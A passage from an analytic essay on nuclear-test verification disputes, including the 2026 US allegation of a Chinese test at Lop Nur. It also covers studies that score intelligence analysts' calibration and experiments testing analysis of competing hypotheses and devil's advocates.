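The Chayeses' explanations hardly apply to Krasnoyarsk. The rule about location was clear, and the Soviet government chose to break it, apparently because building farther north would have cost much more. Photographs showed directly where the radar stood and which way it faced, so they were much better evidence than seismic magnitudes were for yields. American officials had less success judging the radar's purpose. They suspected it might be part of a nationwide missile defense, but the Soviets seem to have wanted it for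 early warning.

### A tremor in the Kara Sea

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. American satellites had seen activity at the site around the same time, and officials suspected a secret test. Within two weeks, newspapers had reported the suspicion and Washington had asked Moscow for an explanation.

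Seismologists then located the event more precisely, under the Kara Sea and more than 100 kilometers from the test site. A smaller tremor had followed a few hours later, as often happens after an earthquake. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim, also of Columbia, argued in *Testing the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) that the records pointed to an earthquake. In November, after outside experts reviewed the evidence, the CIA accepted that the event was in the sea and was not a nuclear test.

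The satellite images and the seismic signal had seemed to support each other only while analysts thought both came from the same place. The activity in the images was also weak evidence by itself, since Russia openly carried out permitted experiments on Novaya Zemlya.

### The charge against China

The signal behind the American charge of February 2026 was much weaker. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that a station in Kazakhstan recorded it from about 450 miles away, with a magnitude of 2.75. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said it came from a nuclear explosion at China's Lop Nur test site. He said China had muffled the explosion by "decoupling," which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its force reaches the surrounding rock.

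The station belongs to a worldwide network run by the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The organization's head, Robert Floyd, had first said the network detected no event consistent with a nuclear test that day. On February 17 the CTBTO (2026) added that it had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart," at 9:18 a.m. universal time. The two statements are compatible, because the network can identify nuclear tests only above about 500 tons of TNT and these events were far smaller. Floyd said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

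Yeaw was much more certain. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes him as saying that the signal was "entirely not consistent with an earthquake" and did not match a mining blast either. An explosion pushes rock outward, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves. But it warned that earthquakes can look like this too, especially in data from a single good station. According to the Arms Control Association, NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

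Seismologists can more easily tell earthquakes from nuclear tests when events near Lop Nur are larger. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site with older recordings and found that the event resembled earlier earthquakes more than nuclear tests. Its ground motion was about a hundred times that of the 2020 signal.

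The 12-second gap between the two signals has not settled the matter either. SWP argues that an explosion caused the first signal and the collapse of the resulting cavity caused the second, and that such a pair fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. But Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two jolts so close together can also be earthquakes. The CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart. If they are accurate, the second event could not have been the collapse of a cavity that the first created. The coordinates may be far off because the signal was so weak, but in that case the signal is also poor evidence that the event occurred at the test site.

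Small tremors are common in the region. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the network's data for weak events that its standard processing had missed. He compared the recordings with those of 76 earlier events in an area somewhat larger than France that includes Lop Nur. He found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on June 22. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. universal time, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. The disputed signal falls within those hours, but this does little to distinguish a nuclear test from mining, since test crews also tend to work by day. No analyst had reviewed the results of Kitov's automatic search, and his method can miss an explosion in a place with no similar earlier event.

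### Was it nuclear?

Even if an explosion caused the signal, it may not have been nuclear. In the formulas from the Soviet example, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT with the Kazakhstan constant and 16 tons with the Nevada one, although formulas fitted to large tests are unreliable for such small events. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, told Science that a few tons of ordinary explosives could have caused the signal. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that the yield would be perhaps tens of tons, but could be hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had decoupled the explosion.

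SWP reports a State Department yield estimate of 10 tons, which assumes no decoupling (muffling the explosion in an underground cavity). It multiplies this by 20 to 40, the reduction experts expect from a cavity in hard rock, and gets 200 to 400 tons. It then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This reasoning is circular, because the yield is that large only if China muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the yield is 10 tons, which chemical explosives could produce.

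The geology adds more uncertainty. Decoupling works best in salt, where the largest recorded reduction in seismic signal is 70-fold. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suitable for decoupling because it is in a salt lake. But the Arms Control Association points out that China's known tests there took place in granite and other rock.

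Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change. But China could have used another part of the site or hidden its preparations. Other analysts have found new tunnels and shafts at Lop Nur in recent years. These make it more plausible that China is interested in testing, but they are little evidence of a test on one particular afternoon in 2020, and SWP notes that there has been similar construction at the American and Russian test sites.

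Secret evidence could make the American case much stronger. The United States might have intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, or its aircraft might have picked up radioactive particles. Officials have not said whether they have such evidence, and Yeaw declined to answer when NPR asked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether his confidence is based on the seismic signal, which would not justify it, or on better evidence.

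### What the test ban forbids

If China did cause a small nuclear explosion, whether it broke a rule depends on how one reads the treaty, which bans nuclear explosions without defining them. A group of senior figures who promote the treaty, quoted by the CTBTO (2019), maintained that all signatories share a "zero-yield" understanding, under which the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez reply that the treaty has no agreed definition and that the line is difficult to draw in practice. Experiments that stay below that line are legal, and by SWP's count the United States has conducted 34 of them since 1992.

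This kind of ambiguity fits the Chayeses' argument, but it would excuse China only if the experiment was very close to the line. A yield of hundreds of tons would be far over it, though it could still be an accident. Rodgers and Bermudez recall an American safety experiment in 1957 that unexpectedly produced 500 tons. Such experiments are done partly to check that a warhead will not cause a nuclear explosion if some of its conventional explosive goes off by mistake. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Michigan Public (2026) that there are "benign explanations" as well as less benign ones for the tests of hundreds of tons that Washington says China is preparing. Under Secretary DiNanno, who first made the charge, rejects any innocent account of the 2020 event and says China hid its tests because it knew they broke its commitments.

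China, like the United States, has signed the treaty but not ratified it. As a signatory, it must still avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but the treaty will not enter into force until nine more states ratify it, and until then inspectors cannot visit Lop Nur under its terms.

### The Chinese reply and the Nevada experiment

China says Washington wants a pretext to resume its own tests, a step President Trump announced in October 2025. Ambassador Li Song argued in *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is false. The statement doesn't demonstrate this, because the network would be expected to miss a small test.

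China probably has seismic records that could settle the question. Richards, who had worked on the Kara Sea event, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have data from their own dense network, and he wants China to share it. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the State Department complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. Withholding data is only weak evidence of a test, since a compliant government may also want to hide what its instruments can detect.

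The dispute is now part of a wider argument over arms control. Yeaw hoped the United States could open negotiations with both China and Russia, but Deccan Chronicle reports that China has rejected Trump's call for talks on a successor to New START. China and Russia had also declined the Biden administration's invitation to send observers to the American test site in Nevada.

On September 30, 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at that site to learn how to detect decoupled nuclear tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026) reports that the scientists also released tracers, which can show how gas escapes from an underground explosion. Three weeks later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *美國在內華達州實施爆炸以演練偵測秘密核試驗* (2026) quoted Matthew Napoli, an American nuclear security official, saying that the charge had exploded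 in an artificial chamber 300 meters underground and produced a lot of seismic data.

Those data may help analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal but cannot supply the recordings that were missing that day. Analysts will also have to adjust the results for the rock at Lop Nur, and a mistake in that kind of adjustment made legal Soviet tests look like violations.

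## Scored records and surveys of analysts' accuracy

Yellow rain, Iraq's calutrons and the aluminum tubes became famous because people badly misjudged them. Nobody holds an inquiry when analysts correctly clear a country, so a collection of famous cases like these cannot show how often analysts err.

In August 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd read the Senate a list of intelligence failures. Abbot Smith replied on behalf of the officials who wrote the estimates in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*. He conceded several of the failures but added successes, such as a March 1957 estimate that the Soviets could launch a satellite by the end of that year. They launched Sputnik in October. Smith admitted that a hostile critic could compile a long list of failures and a friendly one a long list of successes.

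Hindsight also distorts how people remember an estimate. In September 1962, a month before Washington learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the agencies wrote an estimate that discussed whether Moscow would put them there. Smith describes the discussion as labored and inconclusive. It left the impression that the Soviets probably would not, but did not state this. Robert Kennedy later wrote that the agencies had ruled the missiles out "without reservation."

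Smith once tried to calculate how often the estimates were right, but gave up. He reckoned that they contained at least 25,000 judgments. Most were too easy to be worth counting, and nobody could check many of the others. Later researchers have made more progress by asking narrower questions.

### How to score a probability

An analyst who gives events an 80 percent chance expects one in five not to happen, so a single miss proves little about the analyst's accuracy. Researchers therefore check many judgments together for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the judgments prove true.

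Suppose A's analyst sorts ten suspicious buildings into two groups of five. Four buildings in the first group and one in the second turn out to be weapons plants. She is well calibrated if she gave each building in the first group an 80 percent chance of being a weapons plant and each building in the second a 20 percent chance.

The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. For a building that she put at 80 percent, the squared gap is 0.04 if it is a weapons plant (0.2²) and 0.64 if it is not (0.8²). The table shows her score if she sorts the buildings into the same groups but gives the groups different probabilities.

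| First group | Second group | Brier score | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | Ignores her own sorting |
| 60% | 40% | 0.20 | Underconfident |
| 80% | 20% | 0.16 | Well calibrated |
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | Overconfident |

Half of the ten buildings are weapons plants, so an analyst who said 50 percent for every building would also be perfectly calibrated, but her estimates wouldn't help a minister choose which to inspect. A good analyst also needs discrimination, the ability to tell the weapons plants from the other buildings. Signal detection theory measures discrimination as the distance between the two curves.

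### Predicting who would seek the bomb

Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) scored judgments that American intelligence agencies made between 1957 and 1966 about whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. He counted a judgment as correct if the agencies gave better than even odds to something that happened, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Close to 80 percent of the 199 testable judgments were correct. Another 54 were too vague to score because they used words such as "could" or "might".

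The average combines very different results from early and later estimates. Miller's online appendix shows that the agencies were right about half the time in 1957 and 1958 and 87 percent of the time from 1960 on. It also gives enough detail to calculate the rates of false alarms and misses. When a prediction of proliferation would have been wrong, the agencies made it anyway in 18 of 25 early judgments (72 percent) but only 8 of 100 later ones (8 percent). When such a prediction would have been right, they failed to make it in 4 of 18 early judgments (22 percent) and 13 of 56 later ones (23 percent). Since false alarms fell sharply while misses barely changed, the agencies had become better at distinguishing countries that would proliferate from those that would not, not just more reluctant to predict proliferation.

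Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Accuracy improved most for countries that they had made intelligence targets in 1958. He doubts that spy satellites explain the improvement, because the satellites photographed countries such as China and India, while much of the improvement was in estimates about allies such as West Germany and Japan. President Kennedy's interest in the subject came too late to explain the improvement, since accuracy had already risen by 1960. But most of the gain came in one jump between the 1958 and 1960 estimates, so it is hard to be sure of any single cause.

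The 199 judgments are also not independent of one another. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, and analysts who were right about Japan in 1961 could be right again in 1963 by repeating the same judgment. All 199 predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave countries that joined it a new reason to hide weapons work. To check whether accuracy fell afterward, Miller scored an estimate from 1974 and found 89 percent of its judgments correct.

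Other researchers have reached a gloomier conclusion. Montgomery and Mount's *Misunderestimation* (2006) called the American record of assessing nuclear programs "uneven," with both overestimates and underestimates. Koch's *Weapons grade*, a magazine profile of Alexander Montgomery, reports that Montgomery studied 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons and found that the United States had overestimated the capabilities of nine. He thought many of the errors arose because existing policy had distorted the analysis.

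The two results conflict less than they seem to. A sample of suspected proliferators leaves out most of the countries that analysts correctly cleared, while about half of Miller's 199 judgments are correct predictions that a country would not seek the bomb. Montgomery also scored how far programs had advanced, which is a different question from whether a country wanted a weapon.

Any such score depends on what the scorer believes is true. In 2010 Montgomery thought American warnings about uranium enrichment in North Korea looked dubious. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall full of centrifuges. The visit made it much less certain that the warnings were overestimates, though it did not prove that they had been right when officials first gave them in 2002.

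*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* closely examines American, British and West German assessments of only two countries, India and Argentina. It found that clear overestimates were a minority. Analysts who knew more about a country's nuclear facilities described them better, but more information about its leaders' intentions did not reliably improve how well analysts judged them. No available assessment mentioned the enrichment plant Argentina was secretly building until after Argentina announced it in 1983. A later CIA paper claimed that the agency had known about the plant since 1981, so scores based on declassified papers may miss some of what analysts knew.

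One of the errors about India was close to a misjudgment of compliance. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Analysts in all three countries had assumed that India would not use safeguarded foreign technology for an explosive. But India had said openly that it did not think a peaceful underground explosion would break its supply agreements. The analysts had relied on their own interpretation of India's promise rather than India's.

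### Canada's cautious analysts

The best scores come from 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts they wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put a numerical probability on each forecast in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports. In 94 percent of the forecasts, the probability was above 50 percent for an event that happened or below 50 percent for one that didn't. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Assigning every event the average rate at which the forecast events happened would have scored 0.240.

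The analysts were underconfident. When they said 75 percent, they should have said closer to 90. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each estimate one step toward certainty on the analysts' own scale would have cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from about 13 percentage points to 5.

Smith's complaint about easy judgments applies here too. One forecast gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which few countries do in any six-month period. Mandel and Barnes reply that the analysts were most underconfident on the harder forecasts, whereas people usually become overconfident as questions get harder. That is a good answer about the underconfidence, but easy questions may still have improved the overall score. The researchers also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the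 outcome was unclear. Including those forecasts with partial scores raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely," and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. But scoring such forecasts is risky if readers have to convert the words into probabilities. In an American study of 99 forecasts, readers estimated the probabilities that intelligence reports implied. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, points out that these estimates closely tracked the readers' own opinions about what would happen. The study may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports.

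### Overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) reports a much larger survey with much worse results. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners took the survey while studying at four military colleges. About three-quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each judged 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

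Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so the typical official would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out its value. People recruited online who took one of the surveys were about as overconfident.

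Friedman also tested whether the wording of a question affected the answers. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to about 100 percent. Across 280 pairs of questions like this, the average sum was 110 percent, and the sum exceeded 100 percent in 244 pairs.

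Friedman calls this a bias toward false positives, where a false positive is any false statement that an analyst believes, not only a false accusation. The bias favors a violation if A's minister asks how likely it is that B is violating the treaty, and compliance if he asks how likely it is that B is complying. Suppose one group of analysts, asked the first question, puts the chance of a violation at 40 percent, and another group, asked the second, puts the chance of compliance at 70 percent. The second answer implies a 30 percent chance of a violation, so the minister's choice of question has moved the estimate by ten percentage points. He can guard against this by asking for both figures.

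A short briefing reduced overconfidence. Before taking their survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not read this material. Nearly all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. The informed group still scored worse than 0.25. Because each official took only one survey, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

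### Why the two groups differ

Friedman's officials gave quick answers to a questionnaire and had to put a probability on every statement. The Canadian analysts wrote about regions they knew. Their managers reviewed the forecasts, and the analysts expected to have to defend them. The analysts could also leave out questions they knew little about, or answer them too vaguely to be scored. Military culture does not seem to explain the gap between the two groups, since Friedman's civilians were as overconfident as his officers.

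None of these studies gave the same people both tasks, so we don't know how much each difference contributed. Review by colleagues probably helps, but it doesn't ensure accuracy. National Intelligence Estimates go through extensive review, yet only six of the 14 judgments that Miller coded as certain in the 1957 and 1958 estimates were correct. Compliance findings get the same slow review as the Canadian reports. But compliance analysts have less freedom to choose questions they can answer well, because they have to judge whether a particular suspicious building violates the treaty.

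Because of this difference, an agency needs to know whether its own analysts are overconfident or too cautious before it trains them to correct the error. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, worry that constant warnings against overconfidence will make analysts more timid. Friedman's two-minute warning helped people who were much too sure of themselves, but it would probably have made the Canadians' forecasts worse, since they were already too cautious.

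### The missing score for compliance findings

The studies here scored forecasts, judgments about nuclear intentions and answers to factual questions, but none scored formal findings that a state had violated an agreement. A compliance finding also depends on what the treaty forbids, and an analyst who is well calibrated on technical questions about centrifuges may be poorly calibrated on legal ones. The label "compliance concern" doesn't include a probability, so researchers cannot give it a Brier score. The truth may also take more than a decade to emerge, as it did over Sverdlovsk, or may never emerge.

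Agencies could still score part of the work. Before an inspection, analysts could privately record their estimate of the chance that inspectors will find undeclared nuclear material at a particular site, much as the Canadians kept numbers in their drafts. Mandel and Tetlock want agencies to monitor their accuracy systematically. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted this, arguing that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

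## Experiments on structured techniques and red teams

After September 11 and their misjudgment of Iraq's weapons programs, American intelligence agencies adopted remedies for bad judgment much faster than they tested them. In 2004 Congress required them to use structured analytic techniques, and most training programs for analysts now teach some. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that, in a limited sample of intelligence papers, the minority that used such techniques covered a broader range of outcomes than the rest. It also reported that the agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved their analysis. Psychologists have since run trials of the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

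### How ACH works

Richards Heuer designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a matrix and all the important evidence down the side. She then works along each row, rating how well that item fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She removes items that fit every hypothesis equally well, because they cannot help her choose between them.

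She then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the fewest points against it ranks first. Before reporting her conclusion, she checks whether it depends on a few critical items of evidence. She also lists future events that would suggest she was wrong.

Suppose A's analyst uses ACH on B's suspicious building. The table shows her ratings for four items of evidence, along with the chance of seeing each item under each hypothesis.

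| Evidence | Rating, weapons plant | Rating, pesticide plant | Chance if weapons plant | Chance if pesticide plant | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil outside the fence contains nerve agent residue | +2 | −2 | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Inspectors find nothing inside | −1 | +1 | 60% | 98% | 0.61 |
| The plant sells insecticide to ordinary dealers | −1 | +1 | 70% | 95% | 0.74 |
| The site has no air defenses | −1 | +1 | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |
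| **Result** | **−3** | **−2** | | | **9** |

ACH's count favors a pesticide plant. But if the four items are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 9 to 1 in favor of a weapons plant. The methods disagree because ACH gives the soil sample only twice the weight of the clean inspection, although the sample shifts the odds about as much as seven independent clean inspections would.

ACH also has no step for the base rate. If 5 percent of such buildings are weapons plants, the evidence raises the probability that this one is a weapons plant to about 32 percent. A pesticide plant is still the better guess, but the minister should be much more worried than before, and he would not learn that from the ACH ranking.

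The technique can also produce a false accusation. Suppose the analyst adds a column for a weapons plant whose managers hide everything they can. She can now rate the clean inspection, the insecticide sales and the lack of air defenses as consistent with that hypothesis, since a careful cheat would arrange all three. Only the residue counts against it, so it scores −1 and ranks first, and the analyst who had cleared B now accuses it without having learned anything new. CIA analysts reasoned similarly when they called Iraq's rocket a cover story for centrifuge tubes. If she used probabilities instead, she would have to divide the original 5 percent between careful and careless weapons plants, so adding a column could not create suspicion by itself.

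In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) suspect that ignoring evidence that supports a hypothesis comes from a misunderstanding of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single fact rarely disproves a claim such as "B is making nerve agent" the way one black swan disproves "all swans are white." They also point out that two analysts who agree about the evidence can rank the hypotheses differently if one gives scores of −2 more readily than the other.

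### What the trials found

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran an early trial of ACH with intelligence analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reported that he had found a significant advantage over less formal approaches. But Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), called his results mixed and reported that ACH had helped his analysts solve only one of two problems.

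Cheikes and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 24 employees of a research corporation, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants assessed three explanations for the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS *Iowa*: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a sailor had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches and stated their confidence in each explanation after every batch.

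Participants rarely mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence in its favor, but they tended to give new evidence more weight when it supported an explanation they already found likely. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation between earlier confidence in an explanation and later ratings of the evidence was 0.77 without analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These comparisons involved groups of five and seven people, so even the large effect on the inexperienced participants needs confirmation.

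Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, to use ACH or any method they liked. The ACH group had just been trained in it. Each analyst judged which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to, knowing the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in each. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities.

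The ACH group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21. The difference could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that ACH helped. Random guesses would have been off by 33 points. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, since the man could belong to only one tribe, but their total averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other.

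ACH did help the analysts recognize which characteristics were most informative. Their usefulness ratings correlated at 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But within the ACH group, those who recognized the useful evidence made no better estimates than those who did not. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH makes analysts think carefully about each item and then gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

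In 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel published a second paper on the same 50 analysts, based on notes the analysts made while working. The ACH group was less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, which were the base rates. Most of that group also broke ACH's rule against counting supporting evidence. Among the other analysts, 80 percent drew up a matrix similar to ACH's without being told to. The experiment therefore compared the ACH group with analysts who were already organizing their evidence, rather than with analysts who used no structure. Because both papers describe the same experiment, they should not count as two independent results against ACH.

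Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on less clear-cut evidence. They asked 227 Canadian university graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. The participants read background checks with words such as "likely" and reports from informants whom the police had graded for reliability. Those who used ACH did no better on any test of consistency than those who did not. Both groups revised their judgments too little in response to the evidence, and the ACH users gave weight to evidence that should have counted equally for both explanations. However, the participants were not analysts, and the cases had no correct answers, so the study could not measure accuracy.

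In a related experiment that Karvetski and Mandel summarize, people using ACH treated two items of evidence as independent even when one always accompanied the other. They made this mistake more often when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. When judging compliance, an analyst who gives the photograph and the truck driver's story separate rows may therefore count the same information twice if the driver was only repeating what the photograph showed.

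Seven articles had reported six experiments on ACH by 2024. Together, the experiments show little or no overall benefit, and possibly some harm. Most were small, and several involved the same few researchers, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit. But the results do not justify requiring analysts to use ACH.

### Do analysts have the bias?

ACH is also meant to keep analysts from relying only on evidence that supports a hypothesis, which many may not do anyway. Researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets pairs of hypotheses with 12 items of evidence already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each. About two-thirds weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 percent relied only on supporting evidence, and 15 percent relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their conclusion when the reliability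 of the evidence changed, compared with only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence.

The matrix's layout also mattered, at least for British university students and staff. They were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when hypotheses were in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of ACH's usual layout.

Still, these experiments provide little evidence about how someone who has believed for twenty years that B cheats would judge new evidence. The Dutch participants had no reason to prefer "Hypothesis A" to "Hypothesis B." They also received the evidence with its meaning already labeled, whereas in the *Iowa* experiment the bias appeared when people decided how much each item should count. Analysts of Iraq had to decide for themselves what a water truck meant, after years of believing that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons.

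### Corrections that worked better

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by correcting the analysts' numbers afterward. If an analyst gives four exclusive possibilities 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, the total is 120, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100. This kind of adjustment cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging the estimates of just three analysts gave most of that benefit.

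Much of that improvement arose because averaging removes extreme answers. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' estimates also improved their ranking of the four tribes, while averaging random numbers did not, so the analysts had some knowledge.

Training in probability may also help. In an earlier experiment described by Karvetski and Mandel, analysts estimated the chances of two alternatives and then chose between them. Only 53 percent consistently chose the alternative they had rated more likely. After brief training with diagrams that divide an imagined group of cases, like the thousand suspicious buildings described earlier, 83 percent did.

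Other structured techniques have had some success. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* (2023) reports that a method for defining analytical questions helped people notice critical information and improved their accuracy. In another experiment, people reasoned better with a flexible set of techniques than they did unaided or with a fixed sequence of steps. But the experiment measured the quality of reasoning, and a well-reasoned conclusion can still be wrong. Herr's *Memory Techniques in the Intelligence Community* (2025) found that memory training helped people recall details from intelligence reports, though better recall does not ensure better judgment.

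Averaging works best when analysts make different mistakes. If they all assume that Iraq must have chemical weapons, or all forget about calutrons, the average will repeat the error. It will also look more reliable because so many people agree.

### What ACH's defenders say

Supporters of ACH object that experiments with neat numbers and a correct answer leave out the conditions for which Heuer designed it, such as long investigations, teamwork and deception. Mandel and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect ACH to work on hard problems if it fails on an easier one. That reply is only partly convincing, because a matrix might help most when there is too much evidence to remember, and 12 characteristics fit on a page. The *Iowa* experiment had 60 items and still found no benefit for experienced analysts, but it was very small.

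Mandel and colleagues told analysts that a truth serum had made the detainee honest, so the objection about deception is stronger against their experiment. But Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH taught to British intelligence agencies with a scenario adapted from the case of Iraq's weapons. The possibility of deception strongly influenced how credible her participants found the information. ACH reduced neither their confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which they received the evidence. One small trial cannot settle the matter, but it tests the objection better than the case of the tribes does.

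We can learn less from the trials about teams, since most participants worked alone. Heuer thought a matrix would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed. In the dispute over the aluminum tubes, for example, it could have shown that the Army's rocket analysts and the Department of Energy disagreed about whether the tubes' dimensions suited a rocket.

The most persuasive defense of ACH is that it leaves a written record. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends the technique for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered. An inquiry could then see how the analysts interpreted each item of evidence before anyone knew the outcome. But analysts could also leave such a record without using ACH's scoring rule, by filling in the matrix with their estimates of how likely each item would be under each hypothesis.

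Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, answers critics partly by pointing out that structured techniques also have analysts choose warning signs in advance. A written list of signs could have helped the CIA analysts of 1973, who kept waiting for one more sign that Egypt and Syria would attack. It would have made it harder for them to change the test each time the evidence met it. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, want agencies to combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. If an analyst states a probability for each warning sign, colleagues can later check her calibration as well as her reasoning.

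### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Another remedy is to assign people to challenge the analysts. A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view, whatever she believes. A red team is a group that does the same, or that plays the adversary and looks for ways to defeat its own side.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic works as well as a sincere one. In experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001, people discussed a problem with someone who disagreed with the majority. Some believed the dissenter meant what she said, while others knew she had been assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led the majority to produce more and better ideas. The devil's advocate sometimes led them to think of more arguments for their existing view. Nemeth's team also varied what people knew about the advocate's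 own opinion, but no version worked as well as sincere dissent.

People can easily dismiss an objection if they know the speaker was assigned to make it. Hearing it may also make them feel that they have considered the other side. For example, the branch chief in A's ministry might assign someone to argue that B's building makes pesticide, listen to her argument, and send the draft to the minister unchanged.

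Devil's advocates can still be useful. In 1990, the management scholar Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments and found that groups with an assigned critic generally made better decisions than groups that simply received an expert's recommendation. Both his findings and Nemeth's can be right, because Nemeth compared assigned critics with real dissenters, while Schwenk compared them with no critic. Nemeth also measured people's ideas, not whether their judgments were correct.

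Real dissenters are often already available. A's team has a chemist who thinks the ventilation is too weak for nerve agent, and the CIA had the Department of Energy's centrifuge experts. Appointing a devil's advocate is a weaker remedy than listening to such people. But when nobody disagrees, as with Iraq's calutrons, an assigned critic may be the only option.

### Team B

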